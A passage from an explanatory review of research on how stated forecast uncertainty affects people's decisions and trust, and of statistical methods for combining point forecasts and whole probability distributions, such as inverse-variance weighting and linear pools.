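Stating the chance of freezing removed about a third of the shortfall and raised trust. It also changed how students reacted when the forecast errors doubled. With the larger errors, the chance of freezing was at least 26% every night, so it was best to salt every time. On a matched set of nights, students who saw the chance salted more often after the change (72% of the time, up from 64%), while those who didn't see it salted less often (58%, down from 63%). The students who didn't see it may have decided that such bad forecasts weren't worth acting on, although the extra uncertainty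 was a reason to salt.

But for the 134 students who got the less accurate forecasts first, the format made no significant difference to decisions or trust. When they later got the more accurate forecasts, they trusted them less and used them less well than the students who had started with those forecasts. Seeing inaccurate forecasts first may therefore remove the benefit of stating the uncertainty.

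LeClerc's experiment also tests something slightly different from the Pennsylvania experiment. Within each half, the chance of freezing closely followed the forecast temperature (the correlation was about −0.9), so a student who saw only temperatures could have learned a good cut-off from the outcomes. Stating the chance mainly saved students from learning that cut-off themselves. In the Pennsylvania experiment, the spread changed independently from night to night, and nobody could have worked it out from the point forecast.

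### Acting too late

Students who saw the chance of freezing as a percentage salted needlessly less often, but they also failed more often to salt when they should have. When the chance was between 10% and 16%, they salted needlessly on 10% of nights, compared with 30% for students who saw only the temperature. When it was between 17% and 23%, they wrongly left the roads unsalted on 65% of nights, compared with 51%. A 20% chance may sound too small to act on, even when a freeze costs six times as much as salt.

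Some students described the threshold they had used, which averaged 31% among those who saw percentages. Only two of the 155 students who saw a chance in either form mentioned comparing the cost of salt with the penalty.

Students who received advice did not do significantly better than those who saw only a temperature, even though always following the advice would have meant making the best decision every night. Adding advice to a stated chance doesn't seem to help either, according to *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, a conference abstract on similar experiments. LeClerc suggests that students distrusted the advice because they were often advised to salt on nights that turned out not to freeze. Good advice will look wrong most of the time when the threshold for salting is 17%.

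### Width, confidence and trust

A forecaster can express doubt by giving a wide distribution or by stating low confidence in the forecast. Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, varied the two separately. In each of two online experiments, 90 people decided whether to send blankets to alpaca farmers in Peru. Blankets cost $1,000 a night and a freeze without them cost $6,000, both taken from an imaginary budget. The forecast was a picture made of dots. In the first experiment it had 20 dots, each representing a 5% chance, so people could find the chance of a freeze by counting the dots at or below freezing.

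The second experiment combined three widths (standard deviations of 1°F, 2°F and 3°F) with high, medium, low or no stated confidence. The best cut-off for the central temperature rises with the width, from 33.0°F to 33.9°F to 34.9°F. On average, people became more cautious as the width increased. They also became more cautious when the scientists had low confidence, but the width affected their decisions more.

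The result for trust was the opposite. People rated forecasts with high stated confidence as the most trustworthy, and the width of the distribution made almost no difference. Forecasters who honestly give a wide distribution may therefore lose less trust than they fear, but a forecaster could also gain trust just by claiming to be confident.

These are averages, and at each width between 32% and 41% of participants were less cautious with low stated confidence than with none. Practice may also explain part of the effect, because the forecasts without a confidence statement always came first, and in the first experiment even a statement of *high* confidence made people more cautious than no statement. It is impossible to say how much more cautious people should have been, because "low confidence" was not given as a number.

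Forecasters also worry about losing trust when they revise a forecast. In a later experiment, people decided whether to close schools after seeing an original snow forecast and a revised one. Half also saw the probability of at least six inches of snow, the threshold for closing. These people made better decisions, and inaccurate forecasts reduced their trust less. Surprisingly, trust was higher when the two forecasts disagreed, especially among people who saw the probabilities. A revision may have reminded people that the forecast was uncertain.

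### Several forecasts at once

People often see several forecasts that disagree. *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025) used the alpaca task to compare two ways of showing them. One display drew a curve for each of seven forecasts, and the other showed only a shaded band between the two outermost curves. The band hides how many forecasts lie near each edge. Its supporters hope this will stop people from treating many similar forecasts as proof that those forecasts are right.

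With 156 participants and evenly spread forecasts, the display made almost no difference. People in both groups acted as if they gave the coldest forecast about three-quarters of the weight and the mildest a quarter. But they waited too long to act, as the students in Washington had. With a penalty of $5,000, the best threshold was 20%, but the average participant's was 31%.

These two tendencies can cancel out. In one set of seven forecasts from the experiment, the chance of a freeze ranged from 6% to 41% and averaged 19%. The average participant would have treated this as a chance of about 32%, just above their own threshold of 31%. Someone who averaged the forecasts and used the correct threshold would also have found it a close decision. Several participants said they were being careful for the sake of the alpacas, and one called waiting for a 40% chance the safe choice.

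The display matters more when the forecasts are bunched together. In a second experiment, 142 people saw 19 forecasts bunched near one end of the range and one at the other. When the lone forecast was mild, most people ignored it. When it was cold, the average participant gave it some weight, but almost 40% acted roughly as if it weren't there. A band would have looked the same however the forecasts were bunched. Whether ignoring the outlier is a mistake depends on whether the other 19 forecasts are separate evidence or repeat the same assumptions.

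The researchers didn't pay participants for their decisions about several forecasts (though participants didn't know this), because scoring those decisions would have required choosing one way of weighting the forecasts. The experiments therefore show what people do with each display, but not which display leads to better decisions.

### Charts, words and numbers

In another experiment, no format for showing the forecast consistently led to better choices. Mulder, Lickiss and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environmental Uncertainty Information for Experts and Non-Experts*, asked 138 people to choose a ship to carry vegetables across an icy strait. A small ship cost £1,000, plus £8,000 if the ice was more than a metre thick, while a large one cost £5,000 and could get through either way. People saw the forecast as a worded probability, a bundle of lines, a shaded fan or a box plot. The fan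 led to the highest average estimates of ice thickness.

The 79 forecasters and academics in the group made slightly better decisions than the 59 others. They got an average of 1.81 out of three decisions right per format, compared with 1.67 for the others and 1.5 expected from guessing. Even this small gap is doubtful, because a third of the score came from a decision with no wrong answer. Its forecast gave exactly a 50% chance of thick ice, at which the two ships are equally good with these costs, but Mulder and colleagues counted the large ship as the right choice above 56%. The choices were also hypothetical, with no money at stake.

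Experts can misread uncertainty even in their own field. Padilla and colleagues describe a study in which researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine misunderstood how error bars for 95% confidence intervals relate to statistical significance. In another, gynaecologists had to work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. The cancer affects 1% of women, the test detects 90% of cases, and 9% of healthy women also test positive. At first, 21% of the doctors got the answer right. After they learned to turn the percentages into numbers of people, 87% did. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of them test positive, but so do about 89 of the 990 healthy women. The chance is therefore 9 in 98, or about 9%.

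Frequencies can also mislead. LeClerc reports an experiment in which people judged a cancer that kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people to be riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second is almost twice as deadly. Words are worse because people interpret them differently, and "probable" can mean anything from about 50% to 95%.

The best format may depend on time pressure and the cost of protection. Mulder and colleagues cite a study of wildfire maps in which the format hardly affected decisions when people had plenty of time. Under time pressure, people did best with a coloured map of several risk zones, and worst with a probability expressed in words or a map with a single boundary. In a study of tornado warnings, a single outlined area caused the most fear and protective action overall, but maps with graded probabilities led to more action where the risk was highest. If protection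 is expensive, the graded maps might be the better choice even though fewer people would act.

The review *Decisions With Uncertainty* concludes that numerical uncertainty improves trust and decisions about precautions, but only if the format suits both the decision and the way people think. A broader review by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, deals mostly with uncertainty about present facts, such as the current unemployment rate. It found little research on the effects of stating such uncertainty. The existing studies suggested that stating it doesn't necessarily put people off, but that the effects differ between people and formats.

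### Paying for a forecast

If people understand what a forecast is worth, they should buy it only when it could improve their decision by more than it costs. Yiannakoulias and Slavik (2026) tested this in *Understanding the value of a forecast using an online game* with 54 unpaid volunteers, who played 153 games. Players had eight crops to plant in eight fields. A crop that succeeded earned its full value and one that failed cost half its value, so planting was worthwhile if the chance of success was above one-third. Players could pay to see the chance of success in each field. The computer set the price at random for each player, between $1 and $100.

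If every chance from 0% to 100% is equally likely, planting without a forecast earns a quarter of a crop's value on average. With a forecast, the player can skip the bad fields and earn a third. The forecast is worth a twelfth of the value of the crops still to be planted, which was $121 at the start of the game. Everyone should have bought it on the first turn, but players did so 72% of the time. They put their crops in the best fields in 78% of the turns with a forecast.

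Players were also more likely to buy a forecast when it was worth more, but not as consistently as they should have been. They bought it about 60% of the time when it was worth exactly its price, and only about 80% of the time when it was worth more. Yiannakoulias and Slavik conclude that players overpaid for some forecasts and passed up others that were worth buying. But they may have overestimated how much players overpaid, because their calculation leaves out the benefit of using a forecast to put the most valuable crops in the safest fields.

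For each extra dollar a forecast cost, the odds that a buyer made a mistake with it rose by about 2%. The researchers have no good explanation for this and want to see whether it happens again. Most of the players were young and well educated, so the results may not apply to other people.

### When a machine gives a list of possibilities

Some AI systems express uncertainty as a prediction set, such as a list of possible diagnoses with 90% coverage. Hullman and colleagues discuss a doctor who uses such a system to assess skin conditions from photos. Suppose two patients get the same list of eczema, psoriasis and melanoma. Melanoma might have a 10% chance for one patient and a 40% chance for the other, but the list doesn't show this difference. With the probabilities, the doctor could weigh the cost of a test against the harm of missing a cancer.

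The doctor could plan for the worst condition on the list, pick the one that seems most plausible, or use knowledge that the system lacks, such as the patient's history. Hullman and colleagues examine several such strategies and argue that the coverage guarantee doesn't determine which is best. A list can still be useful, both because it reminds a busy doctor of a rare condition and because a longer list is a sign of a harder case.

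They also warn against judging such systems by how often the doctor's final diagnosis is correct. A doctor who tests for melanoma because there is a 10% chance of it has not made a mistake if the patient turns out to have psoriasis. The road-salting experiments avoid this problem by scoring each decision on what it would earn on average.

### Beyond the laboratory

In the road-salting experiments, the researchers made sure the stated uncertainty was accurate. In Pennsylvania, for example, a computer drew each temperature from the same distribution that it showed to the students. The experiments therefore show that people can use accurate uncertainty estimates, but not whether they would notice inaccurate ones. LeClerc's students lost trust after large misses even though the stated probabilities were accurate throughout, which suggests that people may not judge accuracy well.

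The stakes were also small. In Washington, a student who made the best decisions could expect to earn $5 to $10, and the first alpaca experiment paid 15 cents for every $1,000 left in the budget. Larger stakes might make people think harder, or they might add stress and confusion.

Some evidence suggests that the benefits aren't limited to students. LeClerc describes an experiment by Anthony Patt with farmers in Zimbabwe, most of whom had little or no formal education in mathematics. They chose between maize and millet, then spun a wheel that showed the chances of a wet or a dry year, with small cash rewards. Their choices improved over several rounds, though this was still a game with known odds.

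In real emergencies, people often ignore even blunt warnings. When Hurricane Ike approached the US Gulf Coast in 2008, about 40% of residents didn't obey orders to evacuate, although officials had warned of "certain death". Before Hurricane Sandy in 2012, only a third of the people later interviewed in New York's lowest-lying zone had left. These cases fit the finding that advice alone has little effect, but they don't show that probabilities would have persuaded more people to leave, because evacuating is expensive and some had nowhere to go.

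Evidence about government decisions comes from inquiries rather than experiments. Van der Bles and colleagues cite the dossier on Iraq's weapons that the British government published in 2002, before the invasion. The intelligence assessments behind it had warned that the evidence was limited. An official review later called it a serious weakness that the public version had not made these warnings clear enough. The case can't show whether clearer warnings would have changed the decision to invade.

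## Weighting point forecasts by their precision

Stated uncertainty also helps to combine forecasts by showing how much weight to give each one. Suppose two forecasters predict tonight's low, and their errors have standard deviations of 1°C and 2°C. Neither forecasts too high or too low on average, and their errors are independent. The simple average of the two forecasts has an error variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, so it is less accurate than the better forecast alone, which has a variance of 1. But a weighted average that gives the worse forecast a small weight is more accurate than the better forecast alone.

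### The inverse-variance rule

If the better forecast gets a weight of w and the worse one gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined forecast's error is

w² + 4(1 − w)²

The variance is smallest where its slope, 2w − 8(1 − w), is zero, which gives w = 0.8. The variance is then 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8.

The same reasoning works for any number of forecasts. If their errors are independent, the variance of the combination is the sum of w²σ² over all the forecasts. Moving a tiny weight ε from forecast j to forecast i changes the variance by about 2ε(wᵢσᵢ² − wⱼσⱼ²). No such move can reduce the variance at the best weights, so wσ² must be the same for every forecast, and each weight must be proportional to 1/σ².

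Since precision is one divided by the error variance, each forecast's weight is its share of the total precision. The combined forecast's precision is the sum of the individual precisions, here 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and 1/1.25 is the variance of 0.8 found above. An independent forecast therefore always adds precision, although one with a standard deviation of 10°C would add only 0.01.

The rule assumes unbiased forecasts. If one forecaster runs 1°C too warm on average, the user should subtract that degree before combining.

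As with salting the roads, stated uncertainty matters most when it changes from night to night. Suppose two forecasters each have a standard deviation of 1°C on half of nights and 3°C on the other half, independently of each other, and always say which it is. Their long-run records are identical, so someone who weighted them by past accuracy would take a simple average, with an average variance of 2.5. Weighting them by each night's stated spread lowers this to 1.7. All of the gain comes from nights when only one of them is sure, and that forecast gets nine times the weight of the other. (This assumes that the stated spreads are correct, since a forecaster who overstates their precision gets too much weight.)

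### Correlated errors and negative weights

Forecasters rarely make independent errors, because they tend to have similar training and look at the same data. In 1969 J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published a formula that allows for this, in a paper that Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, credit with popularising the whole subject. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of two forecasts, the best weight for forecast 1 is

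w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and forecast 2 gets the rest. For the two forecasters above, the better forecast's weight is (4 − 2ρ)/(5 − 4ρ):

| Correlation | Weight on better forecast | Weight on worse forecast | Variance with these weights | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |
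| 0.9 | 1.57 | −0.57 | 0.54 | 2.15 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the worse forecast is like a copy of the better one with random noise added, so it contains no new information and gets no weight.

At a correlation of 0.8, the two forecasters usually err in the same direction, but the worse one errs by more. Suppose the better forecast is 3°C and the worse one is 6°C. Both are probably too high. With these figures, the better forecast's error averages a third of the gap between them, so the best combined forecast is 3 − 1 = 2°C, lower than either. A forecast with a negative weight is therefore still useful as evidence of the other forecast's error, and the user should adjust the other forecast away from it.

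Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) show in *Too similar to combine?* that the worse forecast's weight turns negative when the correlation is higher than the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger (here 1/2). They also warn that the weights are very unstable when the forecasts are highly correlated and about equally good. Suppose two forecasters both have a standard deviation of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.95, so the best weights are equal. If a user overestimates one forecaster's standard deviation by 10%, the formula changes that forecaster's weight from 0.5 to −0.38. This does limited damage because the two forecasts are usually close, but the variance still rises from 0.975 to 1.05, which is worse than using either forecast alone.

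With more than two forecasters, the best weights depend on every variance and every pairwise correlation. For 20 forecasters, most users must estimate 20 variances and 190 correlations from only a short record.

### Gentler weights

Steinhardt and Jagadeesan derive the inverse-variance rule in *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)* but call it "a bit too aggressive" in practice, mainly because most errors are not independent. They recommend weights closer to 1/σ, which would be 2/3 and 1/3 for the two forecasters above. They are not confident in this recommendation, because under some assumptions the more precise forecasts should get even more weight when errors are dependent.

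The table supports their doubt. At a correlation of 0.5, the best choice is to use only the better forecast, which has a variance of 1. Inverse-variance weights give a variance of 1.12, and the gentler weights give 1.33.

When forecasters' errors are correlated, the best weights may differ less between precise and imprecise forecasters than inverse-variance weights do, depending on which forecasters share their errors. Suppose two forecasters with a standard deviation of 1 always make identical errors, while a third has a standard deviation of 2 and errs independently. The identical pair should count as one forecaster, so the best weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Weighting by 1/σ gives exactly these weights, whereas inverse-variance weighting gives the independent forecaster only 0.11.

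Another argument for gentler weights is that nobody knows the standard deviations exactly. Armstrong (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, suspects that weighting by one over the mean squared error would work badly because that error varies so much from one period to the next. Armstrong would rather weight by one over its square root, which amounts to using 1/σ, and then move the weights towards equality, but notes that there is little evidence on the question.

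### The limit on what a crowd can know

Correlation also limits how much a large group can achieve. Suppose k forecasters all have an error variance of σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of r. The variance of their average has k terms of σ² and k(k − 1) terms of rσ², all divided by k², which comes to

σ²[r + (1 − r)/k]

In effect, each forecast's error has a part common to all the forecasts, with a variance of rσ², and a part of its own. Averaging more forecasts shrinks the contribution of the individual parts towards zero but doesn't reduce the shared part, so the variance of the average's error never falls below r times that of a single forecast.

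The average of n independent forecasts would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal shows that k correlated forecasters are worth k/[1 + (k − 1)r] independent ones, which approaches 1/r as the group grows. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived this kind of limit and called the upper bounds "remarkably low":

| Number of forecasters | Worth at r = 0.2 | Worth at r = 0.5 | Worth at r = 0.8 |
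|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Correlations between real experts are often near the high end. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* lists correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. The average was 0.60 for 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who predicted its advertising pages. These are correlations between the experts' answers, but the limit depends on the correlation between their errors. Experts who are all nearly right will give similar answers even if their small errors are independent.

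In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) measured errors directly, using the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023. The survey now has about 40 participants each quarter. They repeatedly drew random groups of up to 20 and measured the accuracy of each group's average. For economic growth one quarter ahead, the average of five forecasters had 84% of the mean squared error of a single forecaster, and the average of 15 had 82%. For inflation, the figures were 66% and 61%. These results fit a correlation between forecasters' errors of 0.80 for growth and 0.58 for inflation. With correlations that high, averaging any number of these economists would reduce the error no more than averaging about 1.25 independent forecasters of growth or 1.7 of inflation.

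The formula's almost perfect fit to the survey doesn't show that all the economists are equally good or equally correlated, because averaging over all possible groups of each size makes the formula hold exactly, however much individual forecasters differ. Diebold and colleagues prove this using the average variance and covariance. They conclude that 5 to 10 representative forecasters provide most of the benefit, but say this isn't a reason to shrink the survey to five people, because a particular group of five may do much worse than the typical one.

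Some of the error that forecasters share comes from shocks that nobody could have foreseen, and no choice of forecasters would remove it. The rest comes from shared data, methods and assumptions, and adding a forecaster who uses different ones helps to reduce it. If ten forecasters' errors each have a standard deviation of 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.8, the error of their average has a variance of 0.82. Adding more forecasters like them cannot lower this below 0.80. Adding one forecaster whose errors are independent of theirs and have a standard deviation of 1.5, with a weight of about a quarter, lowers it to 0.60, even though this forecaster is less accurate than any of the ten.

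Armstrong describes Lobo and Nair's study of company earnings forecasts, in which combining two sets of analysts' forecasts reduced the average percentage error by 0.6% and combining two statistical extrapolations reduced it by 2.1%. Combining an analyst's forecast with an extrapolation reduced it by 5.2%.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Weights estimated from past errors often do worse than a simple average, although in theory the best weights can't. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. In 30 comparisons that Armstrong collected, the simple average had errors about 12.5% smaller than those of the typical individual forecast. Wang and colleagues report that an equally weighted combination took third place for yearly series in the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 data series.

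The usual explanation is that estimated weights contain errors of their own. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, support it with simulations and a fresh look at one of Stock and Watson's studies. It is easiest to see with two forecasts. If the weight misses the best one by d, the variance of the combined error rises by

d² × D, where D = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

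In the first example, the best weight is 0.8, so equal weights are off by 0.3. D is 5, so the penalty is 0.3² × 5 = 0.45, which is the difference between 1.25 with equal weights and 0.8 with the best weights. Equal weights do better than estimated weights whenever 0.5 is closer to the best weight than the estimate usually is.

This is likely when the forecasters are about equally good. Suppose their standard deviations are 1 and 1.2 and the correlation is 0.5. The best weight for the better forecast is 0.68, which gives a variance of 0.87. Equal weights are off by 0.18 and give a variance of 0.91. A weight estimated from T past forecasts is typically off by about √(0.87/(T × D)). With D = 1.24 and 20 past forecasts, that is 0.19, so estimating the weight is slightly worse than using equal weights.

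Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, give the general condition. With m forecasts and T past outcomes, estimated weights beat the simple average only if the simple average's expected squared error exceeds the lowest possible one by a proportion of more than

(m − 1)/T

For the two forecasters just described, the simple average is 4.5% worse than the best combination, so the estimated weights need a record of at least 22 forecasts to match the simple average. With 20 forecasters, ten of each kind, and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the simple average is 19% worse than the best combination. But there are then 19 weights to estimate, and matching the simple average takes about 98 forecasts, or almost 25 years of a quarterly survey. This is optimistic, because the condition assumes that the variances and correlations stay the same throughout.

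Elliott and Liao also explain why the possible gain is so often small. In forecasts of US economic output from the same survey of economists, pairs of forecasters had similar variances and strongly positive correlations. With three forecasters and 40 quarters, the best weights would have to offer a gain of more than 5% to be worth estimating. Elliott and Liao then estimated weights for all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had more than 40 quarters in common. On data that they had not used for the estimates, the simple average beat the estimated weights in about half of the groups.

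*The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) shows that estimating the weights can also bias the combined forecast, even if all the individual forecasts are unbiased, because the estimated weights are random. The best weights may also change over time, for example after a structural break in the economy, as *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes. Armstrong cites a comparison of 12 American forecasting services in which those that ranked highest in 1971 tended to rank lower in 1972, so weights based on the 1971 results would have favoured the wrong services.

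### Doubts about the evidence

Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that part of the puzzle comes from how researchers test for it. They simulated data for which the best weights on two models were 0.25 and 0.75. They used half of each sample for fitting and the other half for a standard test of whether estimated weights were more accurate than equal ones. With fewer than 1,000 observations in total, the test detected the difference less than half the time. Many studies that found no significant advantage over equal weights may therefore have missed a real one. Unlike a weak test, estimation error can explain the cases in which the simple average was actually more accurate.

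Frazier and colleagues trace the weakness of the tests to the usual practice of fitting each model separately before estimating the weights. Differences between imprecisely fitted models can then hide the effect of the weights. They recommend choosing the models' parameters and the weights together to make the combined forecast as accurate as possible. In their example using daily returns on the US stock market, this removed the puzzle. But it works only for someone who can refit the models, and a town that receives finished forecasts from two people can't.

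Unequal weights have also been more accurate than equal weights in some comparisons. Armstrong describes a study of river flow in 11 regions, in which equal weights reduced the average percentage error by 9.4% and weights based on past accuracy reduced it by 14.6%. In another study, on company earnings, weighted combinations had an average error of 52.8%, compared with 56% for the simple average. Weights based on past results also did better for forecasts of wind and rain one to three days ahead. Weather forecasters see their results every day, so it makes sense that they can estimate weights better than economists who get four results a year.

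### Keeping some of the gain

The simplest remedy is to ignore the correlations and use inverse-variance weights. Bates and Granger suggested this themselves. Wang and colleagues cite two later studies, with more forecasts and more data series, in which it did better than allowing for correlation. Smith and Wallis also support it.

The example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 shows why ignoring a real correlation can help. The inverse-variance weight is 0.59 instead of the correct 0.68, but it is much easier to estimate. If errors follow a bell curve, the weight estimated after 20 forecasts is typically about 0.13 away from 0.68, counting both bias and estimation error. The variance of the combined forecast is then about 0.02 above the minimum, compared with about 0.04 for equal weights or for estimated weights that allow for the correlation.

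Another remedy is to shrink the estimated weights towards equality. Armstrong suggests taking the average of the two sets of weights. In the same example, equal weights and estimated weights miss by almost the same distance, and going halfway between them cuts the penalty from about 0.04 to 0.02. In general, if equal weights miss by d and the estimate typically misses by s, the best share of the estimated adjustment to keep is

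d²/(d² + s²)

This is about half after 20 forecasts and 90% after 200. Users don't know d exactly, but the formula shows that they should trust the estimated weights more as the record grows. Wang and colleagues describe a method that does this, published by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler in 1986. It treats prior beliefs about the variances and correlations as extra past data and combines them with the observed values.

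Users can also leave out some forecasters. Elliott and Liao looked for the situations in which a simple average does worst, assuming that all the forecasters are equally accurate, no two errors are negatively correlated and no best weight is negative. They found that the best combination in those situations is a simple average of only some of the forecasts. Users must choose whom to keep, but they don't have to fine-tune the weights. Francis Diebold and Minchul Shin proposed a similar method in 2019, which drops some forecasters and shrinks the weights of the others towards equality.

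Negative weights need the most caution. Most researchers set them to zero, which makes the weights more stable but gives up the benefit in the rare cases where moving away from a forecast would help. Radchenko and colleagues propose allowing negative weights down to a limit chosen from the data. Using the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, they report that this can reduce errors, relative to equal weights, by more than 10% for inflation, up to 20% for economic growth and more than 20% for unemployment. These gains are much larger than one would expect from the American survey, and they depend on choosing the limit well.

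If one series is too short to estimate weights from, a forecaster may be able to learn them from many other series. The method that came second in the M4 competition learned from a large collection of series which models suited which statistical features, then used 42 features of each series to weight nine forecasting models. Wang and colleagues note that such methods need a large and varied dataset, which someone combining a few experts' forecasts on a single question won't have.

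A combined forecast can keep making the same mistake, so its past errors are also worth checking. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* re-examines the example Bates and Granger used in 1969 and finds that the combined forecast's errors were strongly correlated from one period to the next. If last month's combined forecast was too low, this month's probably will be too. Adding a fraction of the last error to the next forecast often improved accuracy more than combining the forecasts had.

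Stated uncertainty can also make the weights easier to estimate. If forecasters are calibrated, a user can read their precision from the spreads they state instead of inferring it from a few past errors, and can change the weights as soon as the spreads change. However, the spreads don't show how correlated the forecasters' errors are, so the user still has to estimate the correlations or ignore them.

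## Combining intervals and whole distributions

To decide whether to salt its roads, the town needs to know the chance of frost, so it has to combine the forecasters' distributions and not only their point forecasts. Suppose one forecaster describes tonight's low with a bell curve around 0°C and another with a bell curve around 3°C, both with a standard deviation of 1°C. Several methods of combining the two curves with equal weights all give an average low of 1.5°C, but the chance of frost ranges from 2% to 25% depending on the method.

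### Three ways to combine two distributions

The most common method is the linear pool, a weighted average of the probabilities the forecasters give each outcome. The first forecaster gives frost a probability of 50% and the second about 0.1%, so a pool with equal weights gives it 25%.

Quantile averaging instead averages the forecasters' temperatures at each percentile. For example, the 10th percentile of the combined forecast is the average of their 10th percentiles (here −1.3°C and 1.7°C). Combining two bell curves this way gives another bell curve, with the average of their means and the average of their standard deviations.

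Another method is to multiply the heights of the two curves at each temperature and rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to 100%. For bell curves, the new curve is centered on the inverse-variance average from the previous section, and its precision is the sum of the two precisions, here 1 + 1 = 2. The standard deviation is therefore √(1/2), or about 0.71°C.

| Method | Standard deviation | 90% interval | Chance of frost |
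|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 1.80°C | −1.3°C to 4.3°C | 25% |
| Quantile averaging | 1.00°C | −0.1°C to 3.1°C | 7% |
| Multiplying densities | 0.71°C | 0.3°C to 2.7°C | 2% |

The town's threshold is 10%, so it should salt if it trusts the linear pool but not if it trusts either of the others.

The right choice depends on why the forecasters disagree. The linear pool is correct if one of them is right and the town has no idea which. Its curve peaks near each forecast, and it gives only a 14% probability to a low between 1°C and 2°C, although its mean lies there. Quantile averaging makes more sense if both forecasters are trying to describe the same distribution and differ only because of errors that averaging will reduce. NFIDD's *Forecast ensembles*, part of a course on forecasting infectious diseases, gives this justification. Multiplying is correct if each forecaster has independent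 evidence about tonight's low. If they share some evidence, multiplying counts it twice.

If the errors were independent and had a standard deviation of 1°C, the two forecasts would differ by 3°C or more on only 3% of nights, and even less often if the errors were positively correlated. With a gap this large, at least one forecaster has probably overstated their precision, which is a reason to distrust the narrow curve that comes from multiplying.

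Multiplying also gives each forecaster something close to a veto, because an outcome that one of them considers almost impossible will get almost no probability in the combination. The logarithmic pool, which takes a geometric average of the densities instead of their product, gives each forecaster a weaker veto. (For the two curves above, it gives the same result as quantile averaging.) *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts this veto as an advantage of the logarithmic pool, since a linear pool makes little use of an expert's near-certainty that something won't happen. But it is only an advantage if the expert has good reason to be so certain.

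### How disagreement widens the pool

To draw a temperature from an equally weighted linear pool, one can pick a forecaster at random and then draw from that forecaster's distribution. If forecaster i has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, the average square of a temperature from their distribution is σᵢ² + μᵢ². Averaging this over all k forecasters and subtracting the square of the overall mean μ̄ gives the variance of the pool:

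Variance = (1/k) Σ σᵢ² + (1/k) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The first term is the average of the forecasters' variances, and the second is the variance of their means. In the example, each mean is 1.5°C from the overall mean, so the pool's variance is 1 + 1.5² = 3.25 and its standard deviation is 1.80°C. If the forecasts were only 1°C apart, the standard deviation would be 1.12°C. So a small disagreement hardly widens the pool, but a large one can add more to its variance than the forecasters' own uncertainty does.

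The disagreement also equals the gain from averaging. If the low turns out to be y, the two point forecasts have squared errors of y² and (y − 3)². Whatever y is, the average of these is 2.25 more than the combined forecast's squared error, (y − 1.5)². Krüger (2024) proves in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* that the same holds for a large family of scores for whole distributions, including the Brier score and the continuous ranked probability score. The linear pool beats the average score of its members by an amount that depends only on how far apart their distributions are. For the two forecasters in the example, that amount is 0.47°C every night.

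The pool is guaranteed to score at least as well as its members do on average, but the best member can still do better. If the low follows the first forecaster's curve, the pool will score 1.04°C on average, while that forecaster alone would score 0.56°C.

### Shared blind spots

Forecasts of the same quantity differ only because of the part of each forecaster's error that the others don't share. In the economists' forecasts of US growth, where the correlation between errors was 0.80, four-fifths of the error variance is shared. If each economist's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the forecasts in a large group will typically scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.45. The error of the average itself will have a standard deviation of 0.89, about twice as large.

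The scatter of point forecasts is therefore a risky measure of uncertainty. A linear pool of full distributions is safer because it also includes the forecasters' stated spreads, but those spreads will also be too narrow if every forecaster has overlooked the same risk.

Two forecasters can also disagree widely without their average being any less reliable. If their errors are bell-shaped with the same known standard deviation, the error of their average is unrelated to the gap between their forecasts. The linear pool still gets wider as that gap grows. Disagreement on a particular night is a useful warning only if the forecasters' precision varies from night to night, or if they may have misstated it.

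With a long record, forecasters can measure how much the warning has been worth. Raw weather ensembles are often miscalibrated, and a common correction replaces the ensemble with a bell curve whose mean and variance are

mean = a + b × (ensemble mean)

variance = c + d × (ensemble variance)

Past forecasts and outcomes determine the four numbers. If c is 0.5 and d is 2, an ensemble standard deviation of 0.5°C is corrected to 1°C, and one of 2°C to 2.9°C. If d is near zero, disagreement between the runs has not been useful, and the correction relies on the average size of past errors. Scientists at Risk Management Solutions, which models hurricanes for insurers, developed this method to value contracts whose payouts depend on the weather. Their work was the first to show that using each day's ensemble spread could improve on the standard corrections, which ignored it.

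### Why pooling calibrated forecasts goes wrong

In 2004 Stephen Hora proved that mixing two different calibrated distributions always gives one that is not calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan extended this to any number of forecasters and to discrete quantities such as counts. They also showed that the mixture is always too wide.

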